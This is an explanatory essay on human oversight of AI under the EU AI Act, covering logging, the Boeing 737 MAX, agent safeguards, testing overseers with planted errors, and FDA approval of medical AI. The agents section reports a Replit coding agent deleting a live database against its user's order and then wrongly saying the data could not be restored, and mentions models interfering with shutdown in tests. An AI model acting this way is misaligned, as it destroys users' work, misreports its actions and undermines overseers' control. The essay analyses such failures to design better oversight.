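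**Logs.** Some problems show up only in the records. A draft standard on logging went to DIN and Europe's other national standards bodies for comment in May 2026. It would require AI systems to record events automatically throughout their life, including changes in inputs, accuracy and security. An "event" can also be an expected change that doesn't happen, such as a daily batch of interviews that never arrives. Where the possible harm is irreversible, the provider must arrange for the logs to be kept long enough for someone to identify the harm and trace its cause.

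AESIA also wants the log to record both what the system proposed or did and what the person finally decided. Both are needed to calculate how often recruiters override the tool, and to tell the next shift that they had to override it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The best-documented failure of intervention tools involved conventional flight software, not AI. Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, Lion Air flight 610 off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, gives the fullest account of how Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let this happen.

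Both crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Boeing added it because the aircraft's larger, repositioned engines affected its stability in some conditions. If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one, which gave wrong readings on both flights.

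#### What the pilots could switch off

Pilots had several ways to resist, and each had a flaw.

On earlier 737s, pilots could interrupt automatic nose-down movement of the stabiliser by pulling back on the control column. According to *connecting dots from command to action* (2019), a post on the engineer's blog Satcom Guru, Boeing designed MCAS to continue even when the pilot was pulling back hard.

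Pilots could press thumb switches on the column to move the stabiliser back electrically, but once they released the switches, MCAS could reset and push the nose down again. FAA (2021) lists these repeated commands and the reliance on a single sensor among the safety issues. The Lion Air pilots countered MCAS more than 20 times before they lost control.

Finally, they could flip two cutout switches, which removed electrical power from the stabiliser. This stopped MCAS but also disabled the thumb switches, so the pilots had to move the stabiliser with a hand crank. On the previous model, the 737 NG, one of the two switches could turn off only the automatic controls. HeraldNet's *Boeing altered key switches in 737 Max cockpit* reports that on the MAX either switch turned off all electric control of the stabiliser.

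The cutout switches did save one flight. On 28 October 2018, the day before the Lion Air crash, MCAS activated wrongly on the same aircraft. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to use the switches, and they landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but not the use of the switches, so the next crew did not learn what had worked.

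The Ethiopian crew also used the switches. KUOW's *Old 737 switch could have saved Ethiopian flight, engineer says* recounts that they then tried to crank the stabiliser by hand and could not. They appear to have turned the power back on, after which MCAS pushed the nose down again. Peter Lemme, a former Boeing flight-controls engineer who writes the Satcom Guru blog, thinks the older switches would have given them a way to recover. Boeing disagrees. It says the correct procedure was always to use both switches, which would have cut the thumb switches on the older aircraft too. Lemme would presumably reply that Boeing could have changed the procedure after the first crash if it had kept the old wiring.

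In Article 14's terms, the pilots could override the system only temporarily, and stopping it also disabled their easiest way to undo the damage.

#### What the pilots were not told

In March 2016, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove references to MCAS from the flight crew's operations manual, and the FAA agreed. Most pilots did not know the system existed until after the Lion Air crash. In 2012, Boeing had considered an indicator that would show when MCAS failed to activate, but never built it as a separate light. Human factors experts told the committee that a display of what MCAS was doing could have reduced the confusion.

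The aircraft was also supposed to have an "AOA Disagree" alert, which warns pilots when the two sensors give different readings. Boeing had tied it to an optional display, so it did not work on about 80% of the fleet, according to Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed “culture of concealment” in 737 MAX design, report says*. Boeing knew this, kept delivering the aircraft, and planned to fix the alert in a 2020 software update. A working alert might have pointed the crew towards the faulty sensor, though it would not have disabled MCAS. The pilots had many other warnings, perhaps too many. The FAA had let Boeing leave out a system, common on newly certified aircraft since 1982, that helps pilots prioritise simultaneous alerts.

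#### What certification missed

The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond to a fault of this kind within four seconds. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". Four Boeing employees who were authorised to act on the FAA's behalf knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. The committee also said that Boeing had no legal duty to disclose the result.

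Boeing staff had also planned in 2013 to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might bring more certification work and pilot training. Neither Boeing nor the FAA classed it as safety-critical. In March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabiliser further at low speed. Within hours, the company asked to remove MCAS from the manual. The FAA officials who agreed to the removal did not hear about the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. (The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions.)

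Both Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with the rules. If so, that is a more serious problem for pre-market approval than a breach would be, because it means the rules could be followed without catching the flaws. An examiner with a checklist could have confirmed that the cockpit had a cutout switch, that it cut the power and that pilots had a procedure for using it. These checks would not have shown that pilots needed ten seconds to recognise the fault, or that after using the switch they would have to turn a crank by hand and might be unable to.

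Before the MAX returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once for each high reading. It also restored the column as an override, limiting the system's power so that pilots could always counter it by pulling back.

### AI agents that act through software

An AI agent works towards a goal by taking actions in other software, such as running commands, sending messages or buying things. Each action can have real effects before a person has looked at it.

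In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes without his permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then wrongly reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it with Replit's rollback function. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began separating test databases from live ones and developing a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

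Article 14 would probably not have applied, because general coding is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. But the incident is a good test of what the four functions require when the system is an agent. Lemkin's order to change nothing was only text in the model's input, and no other software enforced it.

**Access and spending limits** would have helped most. An agent that has credentials only for a test copy cannot delete the live database, even if it badly misunderstands its task. Spending limits work the same way if the bank or payment service enforces them. The limit should cover total spending, because an agent allowed to spend up to $20 per purchase without approval can still spend $500 in 25 purchases.

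**Approval before irreversible actions** is the agent's version of a held output. Asking for approval of every action would not provide meaningful oversight, since users of coding agents already approve the great majority of requests. If an agent takes 200 actions in an afternoon and only five of them delete data, send a message or spend money, a person can review those five carefully. Software outside the model should identify which actions need approval, because the agent may not recognise that a command is destructive. The request should state the consequence ("this deletes 1,200 live records"), and the approval should cover only that exact action. Otherwise the agent might get approval for one command and then run another.

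**Pause** must halt everything the agent has started. The Machinery Regulation requires the stop controls on linked machines to stop related equipment too, if leaving it running could be dangerous. For an agent, the related equipment includes other agents working for it, scheduled jobs and messages waiting to go out. Some models have interfered with shutdown in tests, so the stop must not depend on the model's cooperation. The overseer needs a control outside the agent that withdraws its credentials, halts its programs and preserves its records so she can see what it was doing.

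**Rollback** restores files or a database to an earlier copy. The agent must not be able to delete or alter the copies, and the deployer should practise restoring them before it needs to. Lemkin's case also shows why the user should test the rollback function directly instead of relying on what the agent says about it. Even when rollback works, it restores only systems that keep copies. It can bring back 1,200 deleted records, but it can't recall an email that a customer has read or reverse a payment unless the recipient or the bank agrees to return the money.

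## Testing human oversight before release

It is much harder for a provider to show that people will press an override button when they should than to show that the button works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to try to test this. An auditor can go through a checklist, or researchers can have real overseers monitor the system and count the problems they catch.

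### Checklists and experiments

Langer and colleagues' sample checklist includes whether the overseer has been told that she may trust the system too much, whether she has had adequate training in its capacities and limits, and whether there is a stop button. These items come almost word for word from Article 14, and an auditor could tick them off in minutes. But meeting them does not ensure effective oversight. The physicians in the ChatGPT-4o trial, who had 20 hours of training in evaluating AI output, might well have met the first two, and the Boeing 737 MAX's cutout switches would probably have met the third.

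Longer checklists don't solve this. An auditor could also check the overseer's qualifications or the length of her shifts, but Langer and colleagues point out that there is no natural place to stop adding items.

Checklists are still useful, because a system without a stop button should fail before anyone pays for an experiment. They also help a provider collect evidence, which is one purpose of the questions in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, a paper by university researchers and staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. The paper leaves an empirical evaluation of its toolkit to future work.

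An experiment can measure whether human oversight works, but it takes time and requires people who know how to run studies of human behaviour. The result may not hold in another workplace. It is also unclear when to repeat the test, since a software update or a change of staff could invalidate the old result.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with experiments, for instance by running an experiment when the checklist gives an unclear result. But the most worrying system may satisfy every item on the checklist, and then no experiment would be run. It would be better to base that decision on how much the provider relies on the overseers. If the provider assumes in its risk assessment that recruiters will remove half of the tool's errors, it should have to show that they do.

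### A test procedure

For the recruitment tool, the provider would start by listing the ways the tool could do harm, what an overseer should do about each, and how much time she would have to do it. The draft European standard has separate clauses on risk scenarios and on the time available to react. If the tool misreads a foreign degree, a recruiter should override the rejection before the letter goes out. If a faulty update rejects everyone with a foreign degree, she should stop the tool. An analyst should look for slight bias against older applicants, so the test for that has to use months of results rather than single files.

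The provider should also write down what counts as a pass before anyone sees a result. Langer and colleagues warn that, without concrete standards, people can defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best one possible.

Next, it recruits participants similar to the future overseers, who Faas and colleagues say are usually experts in the subject or people trained to detect AI failures. Here the participants would be working recruiters from several employers, not the engineers who built the tool and know where it fails. They need the same training, time per application and incentives as the customers' staff. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward people for accepting outputs quickly, and a test without those targets would make oversight look better than it is.

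The provider then plants errors in outputs for which it knows the correct answers. AESIA, the Spanish agency, recommends a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces some wrong outputs. In AESIA's example, an insulin system proposes an unsuitable dose, and the doctor must notice the error, mark the dose as wrong and enter the right one. The mode should work only in test environments, because an error planted in live use could lead to a real mistake. The deployer can also use the mode for its own tests before the system goes live and for training staff.

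Real errors from the tool's development make better test material than invented ones, which may be too obvious. The share of wrong outputs should match the share in real use, which is 4% for this tool. Someone also has to establish the right answer for every application, including those the tool got right, because wrongful overrides can't be counted without it. This is likely to be the most laborious part of the test.

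Sometimes a test case has no agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a provider that expects its hiring tool to select each minority group at no less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Ten women and ten men apply, and the tool picks three women and four men for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's threshold, but the difference is one person. An overseer might reasonably judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law does not make the provider's threshold the legal standard, so it would be a mistake to score that judgment as a miss.

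During the test, the researchers record how many planted errors the recruiters catch, how many correct outputs they overturn, and how long they take. When overseers have only minutes or seconds to act, the slowest reactions matter more than the average. For example, if harm occurs after eight seconds and one overseer in ten needs eleven to react, that overseer will be too late even if the average is four.

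Then comes the comparison with the tool alone and the recruiters alone. The recruiters can judge the same applications twice, some weeks apart and in random order, as the clinicians did in the knee-scan study, or the researchers can assign different recruiters at random to work with and without the tool. Suppose a test with 1,500 applications gives these results:

| Who decides | Errors left in 1,500 decisions |
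|---|---|
| The tool alone | 60 |
| Recruiters alone | 150 |
| Recruiters overseeing the tool | 96 |

The recruiters caught 36 of the tool's 60 errors but overturned 72 of its 1,440 correct outputs, so their oversight added a net 36 errors. A provider that left out the first row would conceal this increase, but could still truthfully advertise that the tool cuts recruiters' mistakes by more than a third.

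Finally, the provider fixes the design and tests it again. Gaube and colleagues' account of monitoring and intervention helps the provider find out what went wrong. The recruiters may not have had the information, or they may have missed or misread it. They may also have understood that the output was wrong but lacked the authority, the time or a usable control.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists several ways to reduce over-reliance. The software can make the overseer record her own judgement before it shows its recommendation, or show a range instead of a single figure. It can prompt her for a reason when she agrees as well as when she disagrees. The deployer can reduce the workload and audit a sample of the cases where she agreed.

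Asking recruiters for reasons when they accept an output, as well as when they override it, would remove the extra effort that discourages overrides. But at two minutes each, reasons for all 1,000 outputs would take 33 hours a day, and the two recruiters have only 14 between them. If they review only the 125 outputs that the tool marks as uncertain, the reasons take about four hours.

### How many errors to plant

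Suppose overseers catch each error with probability *c*, independently of the others. The chance that they catch all of *n* planted errors is then *c* multiplied by itself *n* times. For *c* = 0.95 and *n* = 59,

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0485

Overseers who catch 95% of errors or fewer would have less than a 5% chance of catching all 59 errors in a test. If they catch all 59, the provider can claim with 95% confidence that they catch at least 95% of errors like these. With 58 errors, the chance would be 5.1%, slightly too high for that claim.

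Even a few misses weaken the claim considerably:

| Errors missed | Catch rate the provider can claim after planting 59 | Errors it would have had to plant to claim 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 95% | 59 |
| 1 | At least 92% | 93 |
| 2 | At least 90% (rounded) | 124 |
| 3 | At least 87% | 153 |

The provider has to choose the number of planted errors in advance. If it plants 59, finds that the overseers missed one, and then extends the test to 93, it has had two chances to pass, and the confidence is no longer 95%. Repeating the whole test has the same effect. Overseers who catch exactly 95% of errors have about a 5% chance of a perfect score in one test, but about a 39% chance of at least one perfect score in ten tests. A provider that reports only its last round may therefore have passed by luck. Each new round should use new applications, preferably with new recruiters, and the file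 should include the rounds that failed.

The perfect-score test is also hard to pass, since overseers who catch 99% of errors would fail it 45% of the time. People in published experiments caught between a fifth and two-thirds of errors, so most providers would do better to estimate the catch rate than to try to prove that it exceeds 95%. If recruiters catch 36 of 60 planted errors, the true rate is probably between about 47% and 72%. That range is wide but narrow enough to answer the question in the example above, because even at 72% the recruiters would have removed only 43 errors while adding 72.

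All this assumes that the results are independent, which they rarely are. A careful recruiter tends to catch many errors and a careless one few, so thirty results from one person contain less information about recruiters in general than one result from each of thirty people. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of results by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

where *m* is the number of errors each person sees and *r* is the correlation between results from the same person. If *r* is 0.1, sixty errors shared between two recruiters are worth only about 15 independent ones. Shared among twenty recruiters, they are worth 50. The errors must differ as well. Sixty misread foreign degrees show whether recruiters catch misread foreign degrees.

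Using more people, however, shortens each person's session. Twenty recruiters sharing 1,500 applications would each finish their 75 in about an hour, at 50 seconds per application, but in real use each would face 500 a day. At least some of the recruiters should therefore work a full day, or the test will miss the effect of fatigue.

### Why many planted errors make the test too easy

At a realistic error rate of 4%, a test with 59 errors needs 1,475 outputs, which would take recruiters about 20 hours to review. If the provider made half of the outputs wrong, recruiters would need to review only 118, which would take under two hours.

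The recruiters would then do better in the test than at work, because people keep looking for errors when they find them often. If their catch rate fell at work as much as it did for the volunteers who searched pictures for tools, a provider could measure a catch rate of 93% in the test and sell the recruitment tool to an employer whose staff would catch 70% of errors.

The short test also measures wrongful overrides imprecisely. Recruiters might overturn three of its 59 correct outputs, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 14%. That range includes 2.5%, the rate above which recruiters who catch 60% of the tool's errors do more harm than good. The longer test has 1,416 correct outputs and would measure a true rate of 5% to within about one percentage point.

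A short test in which many outputs are wrong is still worth running first, as long as the provider treats a pass only as a reason to pay for the longer test. If recruiters miss many errors when every second output is wrong, there is little reason to expect them to do better when errors are rare, and the provider can go straight back to the design.

A realistic test takes longer as the system improves. If the tool made only four errors in 1,000 outputs, a realistic test with 59 errors would need 14,750 outputs and over 200 hours. For errors rarer than that, a provider may have to plant more errors than would really occur and disclose this. Even a test with a realistic error rate somewhat overstates how well overseers perform, because they know that someone is watching.

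### Automation bias and the duty of awareness

A recruiter who misses the tool's error may be showing automation bias, or might have misjudged the same application without the tool. To separate the two, the test needs to include results from recruiters working alone. Suppose they decide 45 of the 60 planted cases correctly alone but only 36 when the tool shows them a wrong answer. Then at least nine of their 24 misses are cases they had got right alone. Better training in reading CVs might help with the others, but for these nine the provider should look first at how and when the tool presents its answer.

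The draft European standard has a clause headed "Testing for automation bias" and a separate one on awareness of that bias, so the drafters seem to think a warning is not enough. The headings do not show whether every provider must run a test, or on whom. In DIN's contents list, both clauses begin on the same page as the section that follows them, so there is hardly room for a detailed test procedure.

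Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers, in vague terms, to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat the requirement as a duty to notify overseers of the bias, and meet it by adding a paragraph to the manual.

The provider's best defence of that approach is that the Act uses the word "enable", so a provider that has explained the danger has done its part, whatever the recruiters then do. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this because Article 14 also requires that people can oversee the system *effectively*. In their view, this makes effectiveness the legal standard, and the requirement would be meaningless if nobody had to check whether the measures worked. They would also let the occurrence of automation bias count as evidence that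 the provider had failed in its duty.

Laux and Ruschemeier's argument about effectiveness is convincing. They are less convincing when they infer a breach by the provider from a biased decision, partly for reasons they give themselves. Tiredness, workload and pressure at work all contribute to automation bias, and the employer controls them. They therefore think that deployers have a matching duty under Article 26, although that article does not mention automation bias. The Act also qualifies the provider's duty with the words "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider could argue that a cheap measure was enough.

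The bias would also be difficult to prove. One wrong decision is weak evidence, since people make mistakes for other reasons too, and re-enacting an employer's whole oversight process for a court would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists who review the conditions of oversight, including the time stamps on recruiters' decisions and what the recruiters had learned about the bias. An expert could reach a conclusion without an experiment if, for example, the time stamps showed that a recruiter had approved 400 rejections at four-second intervals.

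Pressing the duty too hard could lead a provider to worry only about automation bias and have its tool express doubt about everything, which would push recruiters towards overturning correct outputs. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the Act names over-reliance but not the opposite error, perhaps because legislators would rather tolerate human mistakes than let machines make the decisions. But applicants whom the tool had rightly selected could lose out when recruiters override it. A test that counts both wrongful overrides and tool errors that recruiters miss would at least show the trade-off between them.

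### What the provider must record

The Act requires two sets of documents. The technical documentation is for authorities and notified bodies, and the instructions for use go to the deployer. These are the parts that bear most directly on oversight:

| Technical documentation | Instructions for use |
|---|---|
| An assessment of the oversight measures the system needs, including ways to help people interpret its output | The oversight measures, including the aids to interpretation |
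| Its expected accuracy, overall and for particular groups of people | Its purpose, its accuracy and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups |
| Foreseeable unintended outcomes and sources of risk | Known or foreseeable circumstances in which it may cause harm |
| Test methods, data and measures, with dated and signed reports | Where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs |

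AESIA's guide adds manuals for the forced-error mode, the stop mechanism and the mechanism that lets the deployer choose between human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop oversight. Under the guide, the deployer should record which type of oversight it chose and the procedure for it.

None of this expressly includes a catch rate. A provider that has measured one should put it in both sets of documents, together with the conditions under which it holds. An employer told that recruiters caught 60% of errors also needs to know that they were experienced, had nearly seven minutes for each application and reviewed 125 a day. If the employer gives its own staff 50 seconds, nobody has tested how many errors they will catch. A requirement to disclose this would fit naturally in the draft standard's clause on the conditions for measures that the deployer is to carry out.

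If the provider built the hiring tool on another company's general-purpose model, that company may not reveal enough about the model for the provider to document it as required. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* examines this problem at length. Testing oversight avoids the problem because researchers need only the tool's outputs and the right answers.

### Who should judge the result

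Under the Act, the provider of a hiring tool would judge its own test. It would choose the recruiters, the errors used in the test and the pass mark, and could easily improve the score through any of these choices. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, observed that overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives. The people who test the overseers may have the same problems.

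Having a notified body run the tests would only partly fix the incentives, since the provider pays that body. Langer and colleagues also stress that these tests need people with a background in psychology or human-computer interaction, and a body whose experience is in certifying products such as lifts may not employ any. In its *Position Paper on European AI Regulation* (2025), the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research institute, also criticised the Act's reliance on standards and conformity assessments for shifting regulatory power to private actors.

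As a practical compromise, the provider could pay for the test but register the plan and pass mark with an authority beforehand and have independent researchers run it. This could also help the provider in a later dispute. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, when the science is uncertain, the EU's Court of Justice considers experts' credentials and whether they work for public or private institutions.

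### Should the law require such tests?

While the Act was still a proposal, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine called for mandatory randomised controlled trials within the conformity assessment, to test whether and how people can oversee each high-risk application. Its author had run an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice. *Human Oversight of AI Done Right*, from the German economic research institute ZEW, presents similar proposals by the economist Johannes Walter, who wanted the Act to include empirical tests of oversight and feedback for decision-makers on their past decisions. Article 14 as adopted does not require the tests or the feedback.

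The usual objection to testing human oversight before release is cost. Laux and Ruschemeier say that testing every oversight scheme for automation bias could be a "gold standard", but they expect legislators and standards bodies to have little enthusiasm for it. They suggest that a standard could instead refer to the current state of research, or include a checklist that psychologists have verified.

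The cost of testing the recruitment tool looks bearable. Reviewing 1,500 applications takes recruiters about 21 hours with the tool and another 21 without it, assuming they work at the same speed. Establishing the right answers might take 250 hours, at ten minutes per application. At an assumed €50 an hour, the total comes to about €15,000, plus the researchers' fees. A company that sells to hundreds of employers can afford this, but a start-up with two customers might struggle. The cost would be far higher if the overseers were surgeons or the errors were very rare.

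Human oversight of AI agents is harder to test. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list all the action sequences and failures of a system designed to work flexibly across many tasks, and that testing them thoroughly is too expensive for most deployers. The test procedure begins with a list of scenarios, so for agents it can cover only part of the risk. It can still show, for example, whether users notice that a command they are about to approve would delete a live database.

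Article 14 requires that people *can* oversee the system effectively, and a provider can demonstrate this under stated conditions. Each employer is responsible for establishing whether its own staff do so. This weakens the objection that test results do not transfer between workplaces. The law could therefore reasonably require a test whenever the provider's risk assessment relies on overseers to reduce the residual risk to an acceptable level. A provider that didn't want to pay for a test would have to make the system safe enough without overseers.

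*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that until the rules for hiring tools apply in December 2027, only contracts can settle whether the human fallback is real, if anything can. An employer that buys the recruitment tool before then can ask to see the results of every round of testing and make part of the price depend on its own recruiters matching those results.

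## How medical AI is approved before sale

A company that wants to sell diagnostic AI in the United States usually has to persuade the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first, whereas the provider of a hiring tool in the EU may judge its own tests. The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices goes back to 1995, so medicine has a long record of what outsiders find and miss when they examine AI before sale. It is also a rare field in which a regulator has decided what a company must prove when no human will check the system.

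### Three routes to the US market

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) describes three main routes to sale:

| Route | Devices it covers | What the maker must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Mostly moderate risk, with a similar device already legally on the market | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to the older one in intended use, technology and tested performance |
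| De Novo classification | Low or moderate risk, with no similar device on the market | The FDA's general rules, plus any special rules it writes for this type of device, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness |
| Premarket approval | High risk | The device's own clinical evidence supports its safety and effectiveness |

The FDA uses the word "approval" only for the third route, although headlines often call every authorised device "FDA-approved". But on all three routes, the company has to wait for the agency's decision.

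For a 510(k), the maker compares its product with an older device, called the *predicate*. Tests of image software often use stored scans, so the maker may not need to enrol new patients. The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with a still older device. Urs Muehlematter and colleagues traced these chains in 2023 and found that more than a third of the cleared AI devices they studied had predicates without AI.

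A De Novo decision creates a new type of device, which later makers can use as a predicate, so the first company bears most of the burden of proof. The FDA can also move an existing type into a lower class. In 2020 it did so for software that marks possible breast cancers, lung nodules or tooth decay on images, as Ridley reports in *FDA finalizes easier rules for CADe software*.

The FDA's list of AI medical devices had 1,614 entries after its 4 September 2026 update, 76% in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The previous year's total was 1,451, and none of the devices uses generative AI, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. Analyses of earlier versions of the list found that about 97% of devices had come through 510(k), nearly all the rest through De Novo, and well under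 1% through premarket approval. If those shares still hold, the current list contains roughly 1,560 510(k) clearances, a few dozen De Novo decisions and a handful of premarket approvals.

### IDx-DR, a test that no doctor checks

Diabetes can damage the retina, and treatment works best when doctors find the damage early. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have the eye examinations that guidelines recommend. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, lets a family doctor's staff photograph the retina and find out within minutes whether the patient should see an eye specialist. In April 2018, the FDA authorised it through the De Novo route, making it the first medical AI system allowed to give a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image or the result.

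*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the evidence, a trial that enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known eye disease at ten primary care sites. The researchers could fully analyse 819 of them. They recruited some participants with poorly controlled blood sugar to include enough people with undiagnosed eye disease. Michael Abràmoff, an ophthalmologist, founded the company that makes the system.

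| IDx-DR's result | More than mild disease (198 people) | No disease or mild disease (621 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Refer to a specialist | 173 | 65 |
| No referral needed | 25 | 556 |

The system's *sensitivity*, the share of people with the disease whom it flagged, was 87.2% after statistical adjustment. Its *specificity*, the share of people without the disease whom it correctly cleared, was 90.7%. The company had discussed its targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity with the FDA beforehand.

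The system narrowly met its sensitivity target. The 95% confidence interval runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the target. Another 40 participants had no complete expert grading to compare with the system's output. If the system had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%. Most of the cases it missed were milder, though. It flagged 37 of the 38 people whose disease threatened their sight, including all 16 with the most advanced form.

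#### Why removing the doctor raised the burden of proof

IDx-DR reads the photographs without a doctor who might catch its mistakes, so a patient it wrongly clears goes home and may not have another examination for a year. The trial therefore had to show how often the system was right on its own, in the kind of office that would use it.

The researchers froze the software before the trial began. Ordinary clinic staff took the photographs after four hours of training. Specialist photographers then took wider, three-dimensional images of the same eyes and scanned the retina's layers. An independent reading centre judged the wider photographs, so the system had to match a diagnosis based on better evidence than it had received.

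This was a much harder test than one on stored images. An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity in the laboratory, about ten percentage points higher than in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the difference to the stricter comparison, the poorer photographs taken by clinic staff and a less selective group of patients.

Without a doctor involved, it also mattered how often the system could give a result. Abràmoff told Medicine Iowa that "imageability becomes very important" for a system that diagnoses without human oversight. IDx-DR could not produce a result for 33 of the 852 people with a complete expert grading, and ten of those 33 had the disease. If those ten count as misses, the system flagged 83% of the people with the disease. A clinic can avoid missing such patients by sending everyone without a result to a specialist.

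A specialist might also notice problems that the system was not designed to detect. Of 11 people with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, IDx-DR referred only five. The trial was not designed to measure this, and the sample was very small, but a patient who hears that no referral is needed may not realise the test covered only one disease.

Even so, 87% compares well with the realistic alternatives. Many patients would otherwise have had no examination, and in earlier studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite, ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same standard.

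### Tools that only assist a doctor

In September 2026, DeepHealth received 510(k) clearance for software that marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). The software is a *computer-aided detection* tool, which shows where to look and leaves the diagnosis to the doctor.

For software that helps doctors read images, the FDA mainly asks whether doctors read them better with the software than without it. A maker can test this with a reader study, in which doctors interpret the same stored images both ways. The software can miss many abnormalities and still pass if the doctors find them. IDx-DR, by contrast, was used without a doctor to catch the abnormalities it missed.

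The weakness of this arrangement is that doctors may behave differently in a hospital. The FDA approved the first computer-aided detection system for mammography in 1998, and such systems became standard in American clinics. In 2015, Constance Lehman and colleagues published a comparison of readings with and without the software, covering more than 320,000 women and 271 radiologists. Radiologists found 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it, and false alarms were about equally common. The comparison was not randomised, but it gives no sign of the benefit that the FDA's approval had led hospitals to expect. (The Swedish MASAI trial, which did find a benefit, used a newer system and reorganised the work around it.)

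### When a doctor's check removes the need for review

In the EU, a human who makes the final decision does not take an AI system out of the high-risk class. In the United States, a doctor's ability to check the software can help to take it out of FDA review altogether. Congress decided in 2016 that some *clinical decision support* software is not a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) lists the four conditions:

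- it does not process medical images or signals from diagnostic devices;
- it displays or analyses medical information;
- it supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment;
- it lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not have to rely mainly on them.

On 6 January 2026, the FDA loosened its interpretation of which medical software needs review. Software that gives a single recommendation can now avoid review, whereas in 2022 the agency had required several options. Some risk scores can also avoid it, such as one for a patient's chance of a heart attack. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the agency made these changes without asking for public comment, which is unusual.

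The FDA still treats software as a device if clinicians must act on its advice quickly, for instance within 24 hours. One reason is automation bias, since a doctor in a hurry may accept the advice unchecked. Cooley calls this controversial and complains that the FDA cites only a 2004 article from an aeronautics institute to support it. The complaint about the citation is fair, but the agency could have cited better evidence, including the experiments with mammograms and language models.

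I think the fourth condition is too weak, because it doesn't require the maker to measure whether doctors actually review the basis for a recommendation. Doctors who were shown several options were at least prompted to choose between them, whereas doctors shown a single recommendation only have to agree with it.

A sepsis alert from Epic, a large supplier of hospital records software, shows what can happen without outside review. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021, when hundreds of hospitals were already using the alert, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested it on more than 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan. It missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.63, while Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83. The FDA's current rule on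 urgent advice should bring such alerts under review.

### Updating a model without a new application

The FDA judges a device at one point in time, and a significant change normally requires a new submission. This suits a hip implant better than an AI model, which its maker can retrain every few months. In 2022, Congress therefore allowed *predetermined change control plans*. The maker describes future changes in its original application, and if the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again.

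A plan has three parts, according to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The first lists the changes. The second sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, including the results it must achieve. The third weighs the benefits and risks. The FDA's reissue of August 2025 keeps this structure. The FDA wants only a limited number of specific changes in a plan, and its examples show where the boundary lies:

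| Device | Change within the plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care monitor that detects when a patient becomes unstable | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity within an agreed margin | Predicting instability before it begins |
| Software that analyses skin lesions | Use on phones whose cameras meet an agreed specification | Use with heat-sensing cameras, or by patients themselves |
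| Software that finds misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays | Better detection, and use with more X-ray machines | Detecting collapsed lungs as well |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard from the agreed one |

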